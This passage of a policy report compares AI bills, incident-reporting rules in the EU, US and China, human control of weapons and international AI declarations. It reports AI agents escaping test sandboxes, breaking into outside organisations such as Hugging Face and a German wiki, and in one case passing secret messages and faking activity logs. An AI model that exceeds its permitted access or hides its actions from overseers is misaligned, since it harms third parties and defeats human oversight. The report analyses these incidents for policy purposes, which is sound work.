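| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Could block a dangerous model, place evaluators inside companies and limit how fast capabilities grow |

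The MONITOR Act would change the default so that a model stayed unreleased unless the regulator acted. This would protect the public from a careless developer, but an understaffed regulator could hold up a harmless model for months. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would presumably have to find a reason to intervene, and without binding standards it might struggle to defend that reason in court.

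Loss of control can begin before release, when a company is using a model to write its own code. The SAFE AI Act is the best suited to that stage because evaluators inside the company could see the model while it was still internal. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which describes the summer's hacking incidents well. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if that happened in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028.

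The administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, without any of these bills in force. The Congressional Research Service, which reports the suspension, suggests that Congress consider such actions alongside the voluntary system. A statute would at least set out when the government may require a suspension and who decides.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes strong AI legislation much more likely, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). A bill would still need either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto, and he said in November that he opposed any form of robust regulation.

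## One escaped AI agent under the Chinese, European and American reporting rules

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents repeatedly did things on other people's computers that nobody had asked them to do. Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies and researchers who chose to publish it. The reporting rules in China, the EU and the US mostly apply once an incident has hurt someone or damaged something. An agent can therefore escape from a test and break into a company without anyone having a clear duty to tell a government.

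### Three cases in 2026

On July 16, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with the platform's public models. The company had told law enforcement but didn't know whose agents they were. The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to Fortune (2026).

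OpenAI identified the agents as its own on July 21, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters off, and the models had searched for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson said OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. A European Commission official said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

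In the next case, the US firm Frontier Security announced on August 6 that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped the sandbox in which the firm was testing it and reached information outside (DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*). The British government's AI Security Institute had written the sandbox software, which is freely available, but did not run the test. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Kimi K3, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not try to break into other companies' websites.

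Anthropic's model Claude also broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The company disclosed this after OpenAI's announcement, according to Mission Local. Anthropic later called Claude's actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the model only tried to solve the exercises it had been given, and in some cases tried to stop.

Slow detection delays reporting because deadlines usually start when a company becomes aware of an incident. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from U.S. Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. A five-day reporting deadline would therefore have started in July at the earliest.

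### An invented case

Suppose that in March 2027, when New York's law will be in force, a large developer in country A is testing an unreleased AI agent. The agent leaves its test environment and spends two days inside the computers of a medical supplies wholesaler in country B, where it reads stock lists and copies a few files. Nobody is hurt, and the wholesaler's only loss is the weekend its IT staff spend dealing with the incident. The developer finds out on a Monday morning.

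#### The European Union

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems on the EU market to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident happened (European Commission's *Article 73*). Article 73 does not cover this case because a general-purpose agent in a laboratory isn't a high-risk system. The obligations for sensitive uses such as hiring also don't start until December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

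Article 55 is more promising. It requires anyone who develops a model with systemic risk to tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The law firm Freshfields points out that this duty is separate from Article 73. The Code of Practice, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets deadlines for signatories. A signatory whose model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach must report it within five days of learning of the model's involvement, which in this case means by Saturday.

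The initial report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the developer's response. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days after it is resolved.

A developer that would rather not report has two decent arguments. The first is that the Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes an exception to this exclusion for "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase describes a planned trial and does not fit an accidental escape well. The argument is weaker if the agent runs on a version of a model that is already on the market, because the Code treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model.

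The other argument is that nothing serious happened. Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Reading stock lists causes none of these. The Code lists cyberattacks under its five-day deadline, but its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, so both sides could cite the Code. The developer's argument would be weaker if the copied files contained patients' names, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

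A real incident raised the same problem in September. Seetharaman and Satter reported on September 4, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI agents had taken over a German programming wiki in the spring and used it as a bulletin board. The agents were only supposed to read the site, but they wrote more than 18,000 posts on it, according to *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026). OpenAI had known for weeks before it confirmed the incident on September 5. Two days later, the Commission announced that it had received a formal report from the company.

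The Commission did not disclose when OpenAI had sent the report, or under which obligation. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that no one had shown any measurable harm, so it was unclear whether any deadline applied. OpenAI still reported the incident, and a company that sells in Europe and wants to stay on good terms with its regulator may do the same in the invented case, even if its lawyers doubt that the definition applies. Brando Benifei, who co-chairs the European Parliament's working group on AI, told Euronews that the AI Office should use its own powers to examine models "rather than rely on corporate self-reporting".

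#### California and New York

No federal law requires the developer to report. California's SB 53, as published by CounselStack, requires it to report a "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The break-in at the wholesaler hurt nobody, so only the fourth kind, deception, could apply.

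To be reportable on this ground, the model must have deceived its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that escaped through an unsecured connection may not have deceived anyone. Even if it had lied about where it was, two days of access to stock lists would be little evidence that it could contribute to 50 deaths. The developer could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report.

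California's officials read the law much the same way after the Hugging Face intrusion. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had found the question less clear in July, partly because outsiders couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

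The evidence on that point has since become stronger. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving the developer. The emergency office nevertheless told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The main obstacle is now probably the requirement that catastrophic risk be materially higher, which is hard to prove from an attack that did limited damage.

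Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the break-ins at outside organisations. Under California's deception test, this makes those break-ins less likely to be reportable than similar ones by an agent that tried to hide what it did.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, use the same definition of a critical safety incident. New York has a much shorter deadline, requiring developers to report an incident to the state's new oversight office within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. That deadline doesn't apply in the invented case, because the incident falls outside the definition.

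Even a reportable incident might stay out of public view. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public can't obtain California's incident reports through records requests. The reports go to the governor and legislators, possibly with trade secrets removed, and the state will publish a summary report starting in 2027.

#### China

China's main reporting rule covers cybersecurity incidents whether or not AI was involved. The CAC's national measures, in force since November 1, 2025, require the operator of the affected network in mainland China to report. If country B is China, the wholesaler has to report the incident, but the developer whose agent broke in does not.

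Companies must report incidents that the measures grade as "relatively major" or higher, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information or direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). An ordinary company has four hours to tell the provincial office of the CAC. A few copied stock lists are far below this level, so the wholesaler can repair its systems without reporting the incident.

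If country A is China and the wholesaler is in Germany, the measures fit even less well, because the damaged network is abroad and the developer's own is unharmed. The rules for chatbots don't apply either, because the agent is not available to the public. The May 2026 guidelines on agents advise developers to detect and block improper behaviour, but a developer that didn't report the incident would be ignoring advice more than breaking a rule.

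China's February 2025 revision of its national emergency plan added AI to the kinds of emergency the state prepares for. The plan uses the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, so it could cover both an accident and an attack. But it organises the work of government bodies and does not give a laboratory a deadline for reporting an escaped agent.

Comparing this general rule with American and European AI laws is slightly unfair, because the EU and the US have general rules for hacked companies too. A German wholesaler that lost personal data would normally have 72 hours to tell its data protection authority, and California requires companies to disclose data breaches. However, a victim may not know whose AI attacked it. Hugging Face quickly worked out that AI agents had attacked it, but learned whose they were only when OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure.

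#### The answers side by side

The deadlines below are the ones that would apply if the case were reportable.

| Rule | Is the invented case reportable? | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Duty to tell a foreign government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 73 | No, the agent is not a high-risk system | Provider | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days from awareness | No |
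| EU: Article 55 and the Code | Disputed | Developer | AI Office | 5 days from awareness for signatories | No |
| California: SB 53 | Probably not | Developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | No |
| New York: RAISE Act | Probably not | Developer | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | No |
| China: cybersecurity reporting measures | No, the damage is too small | Operator of the affected network in China | Provincial office of the CAC | 4 hours | No |
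| China: national emergency plan | No duty for the developer | Government bodies | Higher authorities | None for the developer | No |

An American developer might still report to Brussels because it sells models in the EU, and the same would apply if the wholesaler were in Brazil. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows, but doesn't oblige, the Commission to share confidential information with governments outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. The warning line that the US and China agreed on in September 2026 is a separate diplomatic arrangement. If the agent came from a Chinese laboratory, the German government might hear about it only from the wholesaler.

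### What changes if someone dies, the power fails or the model is open

Suppose the agent also alters an order, so a drug doesn't reach a hospital and a patient dies. The incident is now clearly serious under EU law, and a signatory has ten days to report it. A developer could still argue that the Act does not apply because the agent was being tested before release. In California, a loss of control that causes a death is a critical safety incident, even without proof of deception. The developer has the usual 15 days to report it, but must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's 72-hour deadline would also apply. China's measures grade incidents mainly by outages, leaked data and financial losses, so a single death would probably count only under their general clause on harm to the public interest.

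If the agent instead gets into a power company and causes a blackout, the Chinese rules require the fastest reporting. A Chinese grid operator runs critical infrastructure, so it must tell its sector regulator and the police about a relatively major incident within one hour. In a more serious case, the regulator must then inform the national authorities within half an hour, and the emergency plan would apply. The national government could know about the blackout within two hours, although the grid operator might not yet know that an AI agent had caused it.

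A signatory to the EU's Code would have two days to report the disruption, provided that it was "serious and irreversible". If engineers restored the power after six hours, the developer could argue that the disruption was reversible and use the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches instead. Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets the same two-day limit for high-risk systems, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73*.

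California's SB 53 might not require the developer to report the blackout. Suppose it costs businesses $200 million but injures nobody. That is well short of the $1 billion in damage that the law requires for a catastrophe without mass casualties, so the developer would have to report only if the agent had also deceived it in the way the law describes. If the loss of control had caused even a broken arm, the developer would have to report it.

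When a model's weights are free to download, the company that made it may not be the one testing it. Frontier Security, for example, tested Kimi K3 without Moonshot, its developer. If a tester's copy broke into the wholesaler, the exclusion in EU law for testing before release wouldn't apply to a model already on the EU market. But the duty to report would still fall on Moonshot, which might never hear about the incident. Signatories of the Code must look for incidents in media reports, research papers and social media, and let outsiders report them, but no Chinese developer has signed it.

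SB 53 likewise puts the duty to report on developers. Governments can also test agents. In July 2026, Britain's AISI discovered that agents it was evaluating had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it published the case itself in its *Incident Report*.

In China, open weights change very little, because the hacked company has the same duty to report whether the agent ran on a secret model or one that anyone can download. This is an advantage of making victims report, even though the threshold excludes small break-ins. Open weights can also help the victim. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material, so it used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

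### Why a harmless escape is hard to report

The invented agent arguably met the Code's definition of loss of control while it was inside the wholesaler's computers and nobody at the developer knew. But developers use that definition to assess risks in advance, and the reporting deadlines depend on breaches and harm. If the developer had caught the agent at the edge of the sandbox, that would have been a "near miss", which the Code defines as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Near misses have no deadline of their own, and the developer has to mention them only if they form a pattern connected to a serious incident it is already reporting.

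California's and New York's reporting rules use the term "loss of control" only where someone has died or been injured. China's agent guidelines use it without requiring an injury, but its reporting measures cover damage to a network inside the country. In each system, officials therefore recognise a loss of control mainly by its consequences. An escape that does no obvious harm might be the best warning of a worse one, but officials learn of it only if the developer volunteers the information or the law's definition happens to cover something else the agent did.

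Arnold and Llerena argue that loss of control should be enough to trigger a report, even without harm, but that reporting should not require it. Both "loss of control" and "deception" are hard to establish, and officials often need the details in the report to decide whether either occurred. They would have companies report surprising behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and security failures. Routine cases could go into periodic reports, so that developers don't have to file a separate report every time a test goes wrong.

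This would cover the invented case, but it would also produce many trivial reports, and a small state office might struggle to find the important ones. The narrow American definitions avoid that problem, but so far they have not covered the best-known AI break-in of 2026. OpenAI itself has asked California for a stronger law, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September the company also promised a framework for deciding when to disclose misaligned behaviour, which it was developing with several governments.

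## Human control of weapons and nuclear decisions

The Pentagon, the Chinese government and the European Parliament all want people to control autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human action. They disagree about when people must have that control. American policy focuses on the judgment of the people who design, approve and launch a weapon. The European Parliament wants a person to control the choice of each target. China's definition of these weapons depends heavily on whether anyone can stop them after launch.

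Suppose an army sends a drone to search a ten-kilometre by ten-kilometre area for enemy tanks. The drone picks a tank by itself and dives at it, but an operator watching a screen can call it off until the last second. The Pentagon could approve this drone, and China would not class it as unacceptable. Under the European Parliament's wording, whether the drone is acceptable depends on what the operator can see and how long she has to react.

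### The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*, January 25, 2023), an internal policy. It requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains the directive's three categories. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised weapon, such as the tank-hunting drone, also selects its own targets, but a person watches it and can intervene.

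The Pentagon can build and use such a drone. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. Supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attack don't need the review.

The ability to recall the drone would help it pass the review. The Department of Defense says the directive requires consistency with its AI ethics principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. But this does not mean that a person must be able to call off every attack. A drone that crashed itself after leaving its search area might satisfy the principle even if nobody was monitoring it.

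The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term" because no single level of judgment suits every situation. This flexibility has a good practical reason, since a ship's gun may have a few seconds to hit an incoming missile, and an officer who had to approve each shot would probably lose the ship. But a commander can also defend a much looser arrangement as appropriate, and the directive contains little that a critic could use to dispute this. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for leaving this ambiguity in place when it revised the 2012 version. The group also pointed out that the directive permits foreign sales, after which the United States would no longer have exclusive control of the weapons.

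A weapon's category can even become unclear during a mission. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. An operator selected that formation, so the swarm is semi-autonomous. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator chose or have become autonomous weapons.

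The directive also does not cover cyber operations, so an AI agent that shuts down an enemy's power grid falls outside it. It is unclear how the directive applies to software that plans operations and proposes targets to a commander. AI already does some of this work in the war in Iran, according to Just Security, and in such cases a target may be chosen long before anyone launches a weapon.

According to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon. The Pentagon has not said so directly, and its policy may be about to change. NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to review and update the directive. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo in December set deadlines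 for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

In June the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". If enacted, the bill would stop a defence secretary from deleting the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but "appropriate" would remain as flexible as it is now.

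### "Meaningful human control" in Europe

The EU has no equivalent of the directive. The AI Act excludes military systems, and member states set their own defence policy. In September 2018 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for an international ban on weapons without "meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets".

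This wording is stricter than the Pentagon's because it specifies what a person must control. A commander who chose the search area and the type of target has exercised judgment, but hasn't selected an individual tank. The drone could still meet this standard if its operator's veto amounts to control over the selection. That is plausible if she supervises one drone, sees a clear picture of each target and has half a minute to refuse. If she supervises 20 drones and six of them find targets in the same half minute, she has five seconds for each, and her veto looks much less meaningful.

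One EU law, the 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, does use the phrase "meaningful human control." It bars the fund, which pays for joint military research, from funding lethal autonomous weapons without "the possibility for" such control over decisions to strike people. A manufacturer could argue that a recall button provides that possibility, even if the operator rarely has time to press it. The rule covers only the fund's money, so a member state can still pay for a weapon that the fund has to refuse.

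EU member states disagree with one another. Austria, Belgium and Ireland want a binding treaty. France rejects "fully" autonomous lethal weapons but is prepared to develop "partially" autonomous ones. Of the 27 members, 23 also belong to NATO, whose principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. A German officer therefore works under an alliance standard worded more like the Pentagon's than the European Parliament's.

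The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has a more detailed position. Its central concern, explained in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is that the user of an autonomous weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, area and duration, and a person who can intervene in time. Under these rules, the drone might be lawful if it hunted tanks, but not if the army reprogrammed it to hunt soldiers on foot.

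### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

China told the UN weapons talks in a 2022 working paper which autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable. It listed five characteristics:

1. The weapon is lethal.
2. It operates without human intervention or control for the whole of its mission.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions and targets.
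5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. The tank-hunting drone would then be acceptable, because an operator can stop it and it distinguishes tanks from tractors. According to the same paper, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous if it always remains under human control, people can suspend it at any time and it complies with the laws of war.

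An army is unlikely to want any weapon that meets China's definition, because a machine that kills regardless of target might kill the army's own troops. The laws of war also already prohibit indiscriminate attacks. China can therefore support a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons without giving up anything it is likely to build.

The condition about stopping could still be useful, particularly if it stood alone. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find and attack targets after enemy jamming has cut its radio link, when nobody can recall it. A rule that operators must always be able to stop a weapon would require it to return home or shut down whenever it lost contact, which many armies would resist because jamming is common. But the Chinese paper leaves open whether a weapon with a recall function that the enemy has blocked counts as one that "cannot be stopped".

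China's idea of control already included the ability to stop a weapon in December 2021, when it published a position paper on the military use of AI. In the paper, China asks governments to keep weapons under human control and ensure that operators can suspend them at any time. It also urges major powers to be prudent and not to seek absolute military advantage. It warns that military AI could lead to "strategic miscalculation", escalate conflicts and damage strategic stability, as quoted by Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. The paper is a diplomatic document, and China has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09 that would show what its own officers must do.

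| Wording | What people must control | Could an army use the recallable drone? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon: "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The decision to use force, to a degree that varies | Yes, normally after a senior review | Internal policy, with waivers |
| European Parliament: "meaningful human control" | The selection and attack of individual targets | Only if the operator can really judge each target | None for member states' armies |
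| China: "unacceptable" autonomous weapons | Above all, the ability to stop the weapon | Yes | None, a negotiating position |

### Votes, summits and the UN talks of 2026

Governments have also taken positions at a series of summits on military AI and in the UN General Assembly. None of the resulting texts is binding.

| Text | China | United States | EU members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, summit in The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Most endorsed |
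| Autonomous weapons resolution, UN committee, November 2023 | Abstained | In favour | Most in favour |
| Blueprint for Action, summit in Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Most endorsed |
| Autonomous weapons resolution, UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Abstained | Against | Most in favour |
| Declaration, summit in A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Some signed, including France and Germany |

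The American position has changed the most. Under Biden, the United States supported moderate texts that China avoided, but under Trump it has opposed or stayed out of similar ones. China signed the first summit text and has avoided such texts since.

Other countries' votes have barely changed. The 2023 resolution won 164 votes in committee, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, and the 2024 resolution won 166 in the full assembly, the United Nations reported. The 2025 resolution won 164 votes, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and 163 states backed the October 2026 resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These majorities have not produced a treaty, partly because the assembly left the negotiating to another body. In its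 2025 resolution, the assembly asked that body to finish a set of elements for an agreement "with a view to future negotiation", as quoted by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025).

The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In March 2026 the chair of the talks warned that progress was urgent because the negotiators' mandate would run out in September (Le Poidevin, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*).

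On September 5, 128 states agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The text was not public at the time. The states also established some basic principles, according to Burkhalter in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* Campaigners complained that the United States, Russia and their allies had tried to weaken the text. Still, an agreed definition makes it harder for governments to use the same term for different weapons, as they had done for more than a decade.

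At a UN arms conference in November, seven member states, including Austria, Belgium and Ireland, proposed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). On November 21 the conference settled for two more years of work on an "instrument" and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

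Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International described it as "pushing the can down the road" (both quoted in Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Fihn seems closer to the truth about binding rules, since any one of the 128 states can still block them in 2028.

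Neither report names China as a main obstacle. China doesn't need to obstruct the talks if it can accept a ban that follows its own narrow definition, and because the United States and Russia are openly opposed, it doesn't have to say how much more it would accept.

### The Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons

China and the United States have had more success with a one-sentence statement on nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their published summaries of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments, and six months before the meeting an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match them.

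The statement covers the decision to launch, but not the information behind it. For example, an early-warning system might indicate with 97% confidence that missiles will land in 12 minutes. A president would still decide whether to launch, so a human would have control in the statement's sense, but the president would have very little time to find out if the system was wrong. The radiologists who followed false AI suggestions were under far less pressure.

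American policy under Biden was broader than his joint statement with Xi. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the administration's nuclear strategy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The word "informing", which does not appear in the joint statement, would cover the early-warning system.

In 2025, Mexico and other countries tried to address this wider problem at the UN. A General Assembly committee adopted their resolution on AI in the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. The resolution expressed concern that technical faults in AI could lead to accidental use of these weapons, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). Like the statement, the resolution is not binding.

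### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, two months after agreeing at a summit in Washington to hold talks on AI. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne, shows that he described the understanding in more than one way.

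Bessent's broadest version was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's term for AI). In the same sentence, he added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which would leave it free to act alone in minor ones. Later in the interview, he said the understanding was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This third version covers only the start of an operation, so an AI system could run the operation by itself once a general had approved it.

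No Chinese text or White House document is known to confirm any of the three. The nearest Chinese wording is in Beijing's readout of the September summit, which affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control" but did not mention military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The only known account of what Xi accepted comes from an American television interview with the treasury secretary, a slightly odd source because the treasury secretary has no authority over the armed forces.

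"Major" could refer to the number of weapons, the likely deaths, the target or the risk of starting a war. The tank-hunting drone's decision to destroy one vehicle sounds minor, but an army that launches 500 such drones could destroy an armoured division. A cyberattack on a power grid might kill nobody directly but still bring two countries close to war.

The word "involved" is just as vague. It covers the drone's operator and the officer who approved the drone's search area the day before. Arguably, it also covers a general who spends a minute approving a list of 400 targets that an AI system drew up. The Pentagon's directive is also vague, but it at least calls for human judgment, while a person can be involved without exercising any.

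### Can such vague statements matter?

The Shenzhen understanding arguably didn't require either country to change anything. Nobody has shown that China or the United States planned to let a computer launch nuclear missiles, and the understanding seems compatible with every weapon that the directive allows. Neither country could check the other's compliance, because analysts can count missile silos in satellite images but can't see whether a person or a program gives the order to fire. Lonergan notes that the AI dialogue and communication channel agreed in September also have no enforcement or verification mechanisms.

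Lonergan still thinks it is more useful to judge those arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to reduce secrecy and the risk of misunderstanding. By that standard, a statement can help even without inspections. If a Chinese planner proposed an automatic nuclear launch system, colleagues could object that it would break Xi's public commitment, and American diplomats could quote China's own readout when asking about the system. Each side also benefits if the other keeps its word, because a false alarm in one country's computers could lead to the destruction of cities in both.

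The nuclear statement sets a usable minimum by a reasonable test, which is that someone can name an act that would clearly break it. An AI system that launched nuclear weapons without a human decision would violate the statement on any reading, and both governments published the wording. The minimum is low, because the statement allows AI almost everywhere else in the nuclear chain.

The Shenzhen understanding doesn't pass the test yet. An AI system that started a war entirely by itself would violate all three of Bessent's versions, but an autonomous swarm that destroyed a division might violate one and comply with another. China could also deny having agreed to any of them. So the sceptic is right about Shenzhen for now, though this problem is easier to fix than a policy disagreement would be. A joint text could, for example, require that a named commander approve any attack on the other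 country's forces or territory and be able to call it off. The directive and China's 2021 paper both seem compatible with that requirement.

Bessent argued that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit, but the two presidents still discussed military AI. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the understanding in writing.

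## International declarations on AI, from Bletchley to the United Nations

China, the EU and the United States have signed several of the same international texts on civilian AI since 2023, but those texts contain little about control. The first has one sentence on models that don't do what people intend. The later texts all three accepted are mostly about access, economic growth and trust. When one of the three has declined to join a text, the most likely reason has usually been an objection to the forum or to international rules in general. There is little sign that any of them refused because of how a text defined control.

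### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. They agreed that substantial risks may arise from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). They added that the capabilities behind these risks are hard to predict because they are not fully understood.

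The sentence is about technical control. It also separates misuse from control, whereas version 2.0 of the Chinese framework describes the spread of weapons knowledge as a loss of control. But "human intent" could mean the intent of the developer, the user or the government. A chatbot that won't discuss Tiananmen does what the CAC intends but may frustrate its users. China and the others could sign this sentence without changing any of their rules, because the declaration allows approaches to differ with national circumstances.

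No court can enforce the declaration, but some of its wording now helps to interpret a binding law. EU legislators reached their political deal on the AI Act a month after the declaration, and Recital 110 of the Act contains the same ten words, from "unintended" to "intent". The declaration's definition of frontier AI had less influence. It covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", according to Digital Watch's *The Bletchley declaration on AI safety*. EU and California legislators chose to count training operations instead, probably because a company can't easily tell whether it meets a standard that changes with every release.

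The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most precise text on loss of control, a statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU. It described severe risks from a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, including by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. The United States signed the statement. China took part in the summit but did not sign, and is not known to have explained why.

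A disagreement about the meaning of control is unlikely to explain why China did not sign the Seoul statement. Four months later, TC260 published the first version of its framework, which describes an AI copying itself and trying to seize control from humans, a scenario close to the one in the statement. China may instead have been reluctant to join the other signatories, since the statement also promoted cooperation among AI safety institutes and China did not yet have one. This is a guess, but it fits Beijing's later conduct better than a disagreement about control does.

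### Paris and Delhi

France hosted the next summit in February 2025 and gave it a different subject. The final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), reproduced by Digital Watch, covers only civilian uses of AI. Its priorities include wider access to AI, jobs and energy use. It praises the work on safety at Bletchley and Seoul but does not mention loss of control. *AI Action Summit*, a report by the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, argues that discussion of risks was also sidelined at the summit.

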